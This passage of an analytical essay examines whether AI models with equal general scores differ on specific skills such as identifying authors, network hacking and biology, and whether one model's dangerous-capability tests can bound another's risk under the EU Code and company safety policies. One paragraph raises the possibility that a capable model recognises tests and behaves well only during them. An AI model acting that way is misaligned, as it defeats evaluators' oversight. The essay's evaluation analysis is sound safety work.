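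This is good evidence that the content of the reasoning matters, although recall may not explain the whole effect. A list of the first nine kings also rules out nine wrong answers, so the model could be narrowing down the options.

False facts recalled during reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41% of final answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when comparing attempts at the same question. Inventing details about a writer's career may likewise lead a model to the wrong name.

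These mechanisms could explain why extra reasoning helped Fable 5.2 most with Reddit accounts it had only slight knowledge of. They could also cause two models with the same stored knowledge to perform differently on a test. One may produce more useful facts while reasoning, stop reasoning sooner, or present more made-up details as recalled facts.

### Telling missing knowledge from missing expression

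These findings suggest a way to test why two similarly capable models differ on a task. The tester first raises reasoning effort for both, then looks for better prompts, including some that require a best guess, and finally fine-tunes both models briefly on examples of the task. If the gap closes at any step, it came mostly from the weaker model not showing what it knew. If the gap remains after all three, the weaker model probably lacks the knowledge.

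Suppose one model identifies the writer of 50% of the texts in a set, while two rivals with the same general score, Fir and Hazel, each identify the writer of 20%.

| Treatment | Leader | Fir | Hazel | Fir's gap in logits | Hazel's gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 50% | 20% | 20% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| More effort and better prompts | 55% | 44% | 22% | 0.44 | 1.47 |
| Light fine-tuning as well | 57% | 54% | 24% | 0.12 | 1.43 |

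Fir and Hazel looked identical under default settings. Fir had learned about nearly as many of the authors as the leader had, but its default answers didn't show this. When the settings were changed, Hazel and the leader both improved slightly, so the gap between them hardly changed. Hazel most likely never learned enough about the other authors.

The tester has to put as much effort into improving prompts for the leading model as for its rivals. If a tester spends a week on prompts for Fir and no time on prompts for the leader, the gap may close only because the leader is still performing below its best. The final comparison also needs texts that the tester did not use to choose the prompts, since a prompt that happened to suit one set of texts may not work on another.

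Fine-tuning is the most powerful step, but it is the hardest to interpret because it can teach the model a skill instead of revealing one it already has. A model fine-tuned on Marta Lindqvist's columns may learn to recognise her even if it had never encountered her. The training examples should therefore come from writers who are not in the test. The model can then learn what form of answer to give and that it should guess, but it can't learn the test writers' names from the examples.

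This precaution works less well for skills that consist of a method. A few hundred examples might teach a model to pay attention to punctuation and favourite phrases, which would help it with every writer it already knows something about. It is hard to tell from the final score whether the examples revealed that method or taught it. The amount of training needed is a clue, because in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, models recovered suppressed knowledge much more easily than filtered models learned it. A gap that closes after a few dozen examples is therefore more likely to reflect unexpressed knowledge than one that takes millions of tokens to close.

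More effort can mislead in a similar way. Thinking helped models answer questions about some facts they had not stored, presumably because they could infer the answer. In author identification, a model might infer that a text comes from a British economist who writes about housing and then name the best-known one. It would get some authors right without having learned their style.

A model may still have the knowledge even if the gap remains after these steps. Chat models seemed unable to play chess until someone found suitable prompts, and a tester can never try every prompt. Fine-tuning might fail because it used too few examples or damaged the model's recall. Outsiders also can't fine-tune every closed model, so they can complete only the first two steps for many comparisons between frontier models. The conclusion that a model lacks the knowledge is strongest when other evidence supports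 it, such as a low familiarity rating, a failure to choose the right name from a short list, or an inability to continue a text that the author published years ago.

Correctly diagnosing a gap between models as one of expression doesn't identify its original cause. Gemini 3 Pro had stored most of the facts from little-read Wikipedia pages but often needed to think to recall them. If one developer's training data mentioned a writer ten times and another's mentioned the same writer a thousand times, both models might store the name, but only the model with less exposure would need to think longer to recall it. More thinking would close the gap, as expected for a gap in expression, even though the difference began in the training data.

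## Dangerous-capability tests on models with similar overall scores

Two recent OpenAI models had the same general score but differed noticeably in their ability to break into computer networks. This is more surprising than a difference in naming columnists or recalling bassists, because those tasks depend heavily on what a model happened to see in training, while hacking depends more on reasoning and persistence, which general indexes measure much better.

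### Two models with a score of 61

On 3 September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* gave the new model 61 on the Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than Sol on Humanity's Last Exam and hallucinated far less, but worse results on tests of office work, customer support and scientific programming offset these gains. On Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, which is probably the closest of these measures to hacking, it scored only two points higher.

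The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, later tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

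Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy contained no weak route left by the designers for models to find. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Each model received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the company's research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost \$429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost \$168.

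Luck is a poor explanation for this gap. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, randomly assigning the eleven successes and three failures to the two models' attempts would give Sol all three failures only once in 364 times. But GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes in eleven attempts are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%.

OpenAI also gave the two models different cybersecurity risk ratings, although they have the same score on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI uses these ratings to decide how much protection a model needs. It rated Sol "High". Before GPT-6 Astra's release, it said it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for that model, and it later concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached it. One way for a model to qualify as Critical is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

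### Which caveats affect the comparison

Most of AISI's caveats are about how far the results apply to real networks. The test network was smaller than most companies' networks, had no cloud systems, and had no security team watching for intruders. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. Sol presumably had the same easy conditions and still failed, so these caveats do little to explain the gap.

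A setup error is a partial exception. It gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, much as if an attacker already had a foothold. Extra access helps only a model that notices it, so the error may have widened the gap. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do, not what the public could get from them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more resistant than Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, so the gap between the public versions could be smaller.

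The two models were also not tied on every index, as GPT-6 Astra led Sol by about four points on the ECI. That lead equals three to four months of progress at the average rate Epoch AI gives for the period since September 2024, so the difference in general capability would predict some of the difference on Zero Energy.

AISI acknowledges that Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. On Artificial Analysis' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol at maximum effort. If Astra is equally efficient at hacking, it can do about three times as much work within the same token limit. Running Sol again with a much higher limit would show how much of the gap comes from the limit.

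A second test found a smaller difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on long attack scenarios and on short tasks that each test one skill:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Long scenarios | 59% | 27% |
| Short tasks: attacking networks | 100% | 94% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 100% | 85% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 52% | 51% |

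GPT-6 Astra leads by 1.4 logits on the long scenarios. With the spread of residuals assumed earlier, a gap that large would appear in about one in eighteen comparisons between tied models, so it is large but not extraordinary. The two models were equally good at avoiding detection. Zero Energy had automated protection but no human defenders to hide from, so it put little weight on avoiding detection and mostly tested skills on which the models differ.

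Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but the two testers may define "hardened" differently, and the setup error made Zero Energy easier than its designers intended.

### Small differences over many steps

Long tasks can exaggerate differences between models. Suppose a task has n steps, a model has the same independent chance p of completing each one, and a single failure ends the attempt. The model's chance of completing the whole task is then pⁿ.

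| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 12% | 3% |
| 95% | 36% | 19% |
| 97% | 54% | 38% |
| 99% | 82% | 72% |

A model that completes 80% of single steps and one that completes 97% would both look competent on a test of short tasks. On a 20-step task, the first would almost always fail and the second would succeed more than half the time.

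The last column matches the length of The Last Ones, an earlier 32-step AISI simulation that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and a later version in six. By the formula, a rise in reliability per step from just 96.3% to 98.4% would produce that improvement. It could also be luck, since each version had only ten attempts.

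The same effect may explain why AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "continued improvement" on short challenges but "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps.

The length of the task probably can't explain all of the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Sol on Zero Energy. If we treat Zero Energy as a 20-step task, GPT-6 Astra's success rate of 76% requires 98.6% reliability per step. Sol could plausibly fail every run with an overall success rate of 10%, which requires 89% reliability per step. Sol would then make about eight times as many errors per step as GPT-6 Astra, a gap of 2.2 logits even before the length of the task widened it.

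Irregular's results support the same conclusion. If Sol had to complete 20 short tasks in a row, it would succeed 29% of the time at its success rate on the first kind of task (94%) and 4% of the time at its rate on the second (85%). Its score on the long scenarios, 27%, falls within that range. But GPT-6 Astra got 100% on both of these kinds of short task and only 59% on the long scenarios, so the long scenarios must require something that the short tasks don't. That could be planning, keeping track of many findings, or completing harder individual steps.

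The formula also assumes that models never recover from a mistake. If a model detects its failures and can try each step up to three times, its reliability per step rises from 80% to 99.2%, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 1% to 85%. Two models with equal skill at each step could therefore get very different results because one is better at detecting its mistakes.

Steps also differ in difficulty. If one step is beyond Sol but easy for GPT-6 Astra, Sol will always fail the task and GPT-6 Astra can always succeed, even if they are equally good at the other nineteen steps. There is some evidence for this on Zero Energy, where AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools. No model had done this in AISI's earlier simulations, so it seems more like a new ability than a slightly lower error rate.

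Partial scores could help separate these explanations. A single obstacle would be the likely cause if Sol got stuck at the same point in every run, while accumulated errors would be more likely if it stopped at different points. This analysis is possible for The Last Ones because AISI scores it by the number of steps completed, but a network without a planned route has no obvious list of steps to count.

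### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Hacking also takes more than one skill. An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then develop a way to exploit it, and a model can improve much more at one than at the other.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, into a specialised version of the ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

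A model can be ahead of the trend over time in hacking without having a large skill residual, because it may be unusually strong at everything. *Claude Mythos #3*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that Mythos did not break the trend once its larger size and the time since earlier models are taken into account, although it did cross a threshold where its hacking ability became frightening. The seven-month lead is strong evidence of a jump in exploiting flaws, but weaker evidence that general scores would have failed to predict it.

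The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to \$100 million in free use of its models to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spent on running them.

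Mythos Preview also added little where other AI tools had already searched. In curl, which is heavily audited software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A startup called AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a known flaw may be much easier than finding a new one, so this doesn't show that small models could have found those flaws themselves. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage here probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter most.

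Some people had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 at hacking. Epoch AI attributes this view partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability was close to GPT-5.5's, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Newer, harder benchmarks then showed a large gap in exploiting flaws. Similar scores on a dangerous-capability test can therefore be as misleading as similar scores on a general index.

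### When hacking ability follows the general score

AISI's Zero Energy report covers only OpenAI's models, but other tests compare several companies. gentic news, in *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds*, gives AISI's results on expert-level challenges in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
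| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, two of the three models that tied for first place in general ability in April 2026, are only 0.15 logits apart in hacking ability. A tester could have used one model's result to make a close estimate of the other's, although the same tie seems to have been a poor guide to author identification.

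Tech Jack Solutions' *Four Models, Three Points Apart* puts GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 within three points of each other on the ECI, yet GPT-5.5 leads by almost a full logit on the hacking challenges. With the spread assumed earlier, about one comparison in six would show a gap at least that large, so this one is not very unusual. But even ordinary residuals can separate a model that usually succeeds from one that fails about half the time.

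Scores range more widely on CyScenarioBench, a harder test of complete attacks. Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview completed 29.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular, which created the test, that the companies' figures are comparable. The three Claude models rank in the order we would expect from their general strength. The two zeros are harder to interpret because a model can be fairly good at each step of a long task and still never finish it.

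Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, scored 32.2% overall in a joint British and American assessment of cyberattack ability in July 2026, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Part of this 1.9-logit gap may reflect a difference in general capability.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has since narrowed the gap, even though Moonshot removed security material from its later training. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models about equal on three new simulated networks. Neither completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on hacking, and its new results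 suggest this has broadly held.

We would expect a steady lag if hacking ability mostly follows general progress. The lag is weaker evidence about models with similar overall ability, because it can stay the same while individual models move several months ahead or behind. Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws by as many months as the upper end of AISI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models.

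General scores therefore seem useful for predicting roughly when models will reach a given level of hacking ability, but less useful for predicting which of two models with similar scores will reach it first. When success requires a long chain of steps, even a modest prediction error can be the difference between a model that never succeeds and one that usually does.

### Biology

A model's knowledge of biological threats may depend more on its training data than its hacking ability does. A model that tries to exploit software can often check whether the attempt worked, but it can't run a laboratory experiment to fill a gap in its knowledge of biology.

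O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiment gives a rough idea of how large the resulting gap could be. Their filtered model fell behind by 0.57 and 0.32 logits on the two sets of threat-related questions, but by only 0.02 on the general tests. Frontier models are far larger, so the gaps between them could be quite different, and a test that supplied the relevant documents might not show them.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous biology questions. To compare companies' models, testers would have to disable these safeguards, as AISI did for hacking.

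## When one model's evaluations can bound another's risk

Full evaluations take weeks and developers release new models often, so some rules and company policies let a developer judge a new model partly by a reference model, one that has already been evaluated. This is safe only if two models that look alike can't differ greatly in the dangerous skill.

### Reference models in the European Code

The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission notes on its website that the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

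Under the Code, a model can be a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The model was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. Otherwise, its developer must have completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer relying on it knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. For anyone else's, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
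- There is no other good reason to think that the risk is unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it meets three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant "light-weight benchmarks", within a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard small increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
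- The developer knows of no difference between the models that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

This rule is better than comparing general scores because the benchmarks have to be relevant to the risk in question. A model could qualify for biological weapons risk but not for cyberattack risk. The Code also calls for developers to leave a wide safety margin for measurement error and missing information. But the rule depends on benchmarks that are hard enough to separate the models. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on some hacking tests, but harder tests showed a large gap between them.

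A developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators, give outside researchers free access after release or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to that report. It still has to do its own assessment of the model. A wrong inference would therefore mainly remove the outside checks, which are the most likely to reveal the mistake.

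The Code doesn't expressly forbid a chain in which each new model becomes the reference for the next, so small increases in risk could add up. If five successive models each gained 0.2 logits on a dangerous task, a 5% success rate would rise to 12.5%, though no single step would look large. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

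A separate, cruder exemption lets developers skip the Code's security rules for a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one they could download for free. But a model can be weaker overall and still be stronger at one dangerous skill, so the exemption is safe only if "inferior" means inferior at every skill that matters.

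### When companies test again

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Similar models can share an analysis if Anthropic justifies the grouping.

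These rules govern when Anthropic publishes an analysis, and it may test models more often. But if "capable" refers to general capability, a new model that matches an old one overall but is much better at one dangerous skill might not trigger a separate analysis. The public could then wait up to six months for the next report.

Anthropic once relied on a more ambitious inference. Its first policy included a "6x scaling buffer", meant to keep test results valid while a model's training was scaled up sixfold. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence, so it had used rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time. But Anthropic was predicting its own models with full access to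 their training data, which is much easier than predicting a rival's.

A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, allowed release under the existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the dangerous thresholds. This test is sensible because a model far below a threshold can have an unusually strong skill and still not reach it. However, the required distance is hard to know and depends on the spread of skill residuals.

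OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one rated Critical also needs them during development. The *Preparedness Framework* itself gives more frequent releases as a reason for evaluations that scale. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

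In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026), Constantin reported that the company was rewriting its safety framework after GPT-6 Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which partly overlaps with the safety framework, summarises how the company meets the European Code and California's law. Google DeepMind has its own Frontier Safety Framework, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists at version 3.0, from September 2025.

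### A limit for the untested model

None of these rules quantifies how much worse a new model could be than its reference, but a few assumptions make this easy to calculate.

Suppose that models A and B have the same general capability score, and that testers have measured only A on some dangerous task. The general score predicts the same result for both, so the gap between them is the gap between their skill residuals, r_A and r_B:

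logit(p_B) = logit(p_A) + (r_B − r_A)

If the residuals are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of s, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 · s. A normal variable falls less than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 95% of the time, so the 95% upper limit for B is

logit(p_A) + 1.645 · √2 · s

On the odds scale, this multiplies A's odds of success by 1.8 if s is 0.25, by 3.2 if s is 0.5, and by 10 if s is 1:

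| Tested model succeeds | Limit for the other, s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 9% |
| 5% | 9% | 14% | 35% |
| 20% | 31% | 44% | 72% |
| 50% | 64% | 76% | 91% |

Changing only the assumed spread raises the limit from 14%, which might be reassuring, to 35%, which probably isn't. On the conference reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.2 logits above GPT-6.1 Sol. Someone who tested only Sol, at 22.3%, and assumed that s was 0.5 would have calculated a limit of 48% for Opus 5.5, just below its actual score of 48.8%. On the six researchers' private reviews, the same method would have given a limit of 25%, but Opus 5.5 scored 41%.

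The inference has three requirements. The test of A has to measure the skill that makes B dangerous, not a related one. Testers have to have drawn out as much of A's ability as users could draw out of B's. And somebody has to know s for that skill, which means testing a good number of models on it first.

Estimating s from few models raises the limit. If an estimate of 0.5 comes from only five models, the multiplier increases from 1.645 to 2.13, which raises the limit in the 5% row from 14% to 19%. With 20 models, the limit would be 15%. For the newest dangerous skills, fewer than five models may be able to do the task.

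Chance in A's own result raises the limit further. If A's 5% comes from five successes in 100 attempts, the limit rises from 14% to about 17%, still assuming s is 0.5. If A failed all 20 attempts, the limit is roughly 25%, because a true success rate of several percent could easily produce 20 failures.

The calculation is also too optimistic when A was unusually weak. Suppose the general score predicts 10% and A scores 5% because of a negative residual. B would not be expected to share that residual, so its limit should start from 10%, which gives 20% instead of 14%. The formula's limit holds for 95% of pairs overall, but B would exceed it more often if a developer picked the weakest available model as A. If the residuals are independent and testers already know well what the general score predicts, A's result adds nothing, and they can add 1.645 · s to the prediction.

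### Where the limit fails

Real residuals may have heavier tails than a normal distribution, with more extreme values, and this is likely for skills that depend on particular documents. With s at 0.5, the normal model puts the chance of B exceeding A by at least 3 logits, such as 51% against 5%, at about one in 90,000. But if, in one pair in twenty, B's developer has licensed an archive that A's developer lacks, and this adds 3 logits to B's result, gaps that large would occur in about one pair in forty. Data from a dozen ordinary models could easily contain no such cases, so the estimate of s would not reflect them.

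A spread measured on short tasks can't simply be transferred to long ones. Suppose A completes each step of a 20-step attack 80% of the time, and therefore the whole attack about 1% of the time. If the spread s is 0.5 for whole attacks, the limit for B is 3.6% of attacks. But if s is 0.5 for single steps, B could complete up to 93% of steps, and therefore up to 22% of whole attacks. When A fails every run because of one difficult step, its score is almost no help in predicting how a model that can do that step would perform.

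Unequal elicitation can outweigh everything else in the formula. Claude Fable 5.2's success at naming Reddit users varied by 2.5 logits depending on the prompt and the surrounding software. If testing underestimated the reference model's ability by that much, the true limit would be 67% rather than 14%. The Code requires developers to match the methods that misusers could apply, such as better prompts, more computing time, tools and fine-tuning. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers report about their elicitation. Their practices include allowing flexible token limits in hacking tests and, in weapons-related tests, counting a task as passed if any of five attempts succeeds.

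Even careful companies have left simple methods out of their evaluations. In the same 2024 review of its first policy, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had not used step-by-step prompting or had not chosen the best of several answers. It thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated the models.

The formula can't cover skills that nobody has listed. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also tells developers to look for other risks, such as those to privacy, and calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected abilities. A developer could therefore have identified the unmasking of anonymous writers as a risk, but only if it had thought of it.

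Adding skills to the list also weakens the guarantee. With ten independent skills and a 95% limit for each, B has a 40% chance of exceeding at least one limit. For 95% confidence in all ten, the limit in the 5% row has to rise from 14% to 24%.

### Successors, copies and rivals

So far, the residuals of A and B have been independent. Two models by the same developer probably share some of their strengths and weaknesses. If their residuals have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the gap becomes s · √(2(1 − ρ)). The correlations below are guesses for illustration, since nobody has published good estimates for frontier models:

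| New model | What it shares with the reference model | Assumed ρ | Limit if the reference scores 5%, s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly fine-tuned copy | nearly all of its training | 0.9 | 7% | 10% |
| Successor from the same developer | much of the data and methods | 0.5 | 11% | 21% |
| Another developer's model | mostly public text | 0 | 14% | 35% |

A successor is usually more capable, which raises the limit. If performance on the task rises by 0.15 logits per point on the general index, a four-point lead raises the successor's limit from 11% to 18%. Claude's long-lasting advantage in software suggests that residuals carry over between generations, though the apparent drop in naming authors from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 suggests that they don't always.

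OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra supports testing successors afresh. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that new internal evaluations and expert assessments first led the company to suspect that the model was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that further tests confirmed this, making Astra the first OpenAI model with that rating. A policy that relied on the model's tie with GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed this. The European rule might have caught it if the light benchmarks had included hacking tasks that Sol could not do.

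Past models are an even weaker guide to how a new model will behave than to what it can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on a discussion forum, objects that the company seems to accept earlier models' behaviour as possible evidence that a new model is aligned with its developer's intentions. The objection is fair. Testers could at least measure how much a skill residual varies across models, but a more capable model may also be better at recognising tests and behaving well during them.

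A model's test results are a reasonable upper limit on the risk of its fine-tuned copies if the testers also fine-tuned it. Light fine-tuning can bring out unexpressed knowledge or remove a model's tendency to refuse requests, so results are a poor limit if they come only from the public version with its refusals in place. Adler's criticism is therefore reasonable, particularly when outside customers can fine-tune a model on their own data.

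Models called "copies" can also differ greatly in how much training they have had. For example, further post-training made Kimi K3.1 Pro far better at hacking than Kimi K3. The Code lists further post-training, new tools and more computing time per answer as changes that can require a developer to update its report on a model.

The risk of a distilled model is harder to bound. A student can miss its teacher's obscure facts, so the teacher's results would probably be an upper bound on the student's recall, unless the student's own pretraining covered documents that the teacher's did not. However, further reinforcement learning could make the student better at hacking than its teacher.

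Evaluations of one developer's model are the weakest evidence about a rival's model, because data, size and post-training can all differ. The Code largely rules this case out by requiring access to the reference model's weights and everything else a full assessment would need. No company has that access for a competitor's closed model. An open-weight model might qualify as a reference model if its developer also shared enough information about it.

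### "Comparable models are already available"

Some arguments for releasing a model rely on that weakest inference. According to a marginal-risk argument, even if a model may be dangerous, releasing it adds little risk because people can already get similar help elsewhere.

Anthropic's policy permits such arguments under certain conditions. If the company thinks that models like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by the risk that others create anyway, it must compare its models' capabilities and safeguards with competitors' in its report. It must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

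This departs from Anthropic's original policy, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The company now argues that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI may similarly change its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

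The existence of a comparable model can be a sound reason to think a new one adds little risk. If anyone can already download a model that is just as good at a dangerous task, keeping the new one private achieves little, and nobody can recall the first. The argument is weaker when the comparable model is closed, since its developer could improve its safeguards or withdraw it. It is weaker still when "comparable" means only a similar general score. If existing models succeed at a task 5% of the time, a new model with the same general score could plausibly succeed 14% of the time.

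Two models can also be more useful together than either alone, even if they score the same on the dangerous skill. Suppose a project requires 100 obscure facts, and each model can supply 50 of them. If the two sets of facts are independent, someone with access to both models can get about 75. The second release then adds about 25 facts, even though the models' average scores are the same. In practice the overlap is usually larger, because all developers train on much the same public text, but measuring it requires comparing the models' answers question by question.

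Every developer can argue that its model adds little risk beyond that of models other companies have already released. If five companies in turn each release a slightly more dangerous model on these grounds, the total increase in risk may be larger than any of them would have defended in a single step. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if their marginal contribution is small.

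### What proxies are good for

Direct tests are slow and expensive, which is the best reason to use general scores or other proxies. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for evaluating most risks. Some tests also need human participants, such as one described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Testing every minor update this way would take experts' time that might be better spent on the models most likely to be dangerous.

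Proxies also have a record of success. Benchmark scores share a strong common factor, so a general score separates weak models from strong ones quite reliably. A model several years behind the frontier therefore probably doesn't need the hardest hacking test. And a proxy can be available before the model is finished, when no direct test is possible.

The common factor is much less helpful for close rivals, which are the models a developer would most like to compare. The scale is also a problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability is a true interval scale, on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. This matters little for two tied models, because stretching the scale would leave them tied, but a correction for a four-point lead depends on how much improvement a point represents in that part of the scale.

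Measures of training are a poorer substitute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace development using shared limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea and shared the company's own loss curve, but warned that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures below. The last column is a capability index that Anthropic calculates:

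| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table, yet it is 12 points behind o3. So once developers use reinforcement learning heavily, loss can't bound general capability, let alone a single skill. Loss might be more informative about recall of facts, which depends more on pretraining. But in the earlier example of two data mixtures, one model recalled every fact in a collection and the other recalled none, though their losses differed by a third of 1%.

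According to oaoage, Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they train the model or format the evaluation text, and that a cap on loss could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable, and one company's loss can't be used to set a limit for another's model.

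Computing power is no better a basis for exempting models. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Exempting models below that threshold would have exempted some of the most capable models in the world. The rule would also become less protective each year as developers get more from the same computing power.

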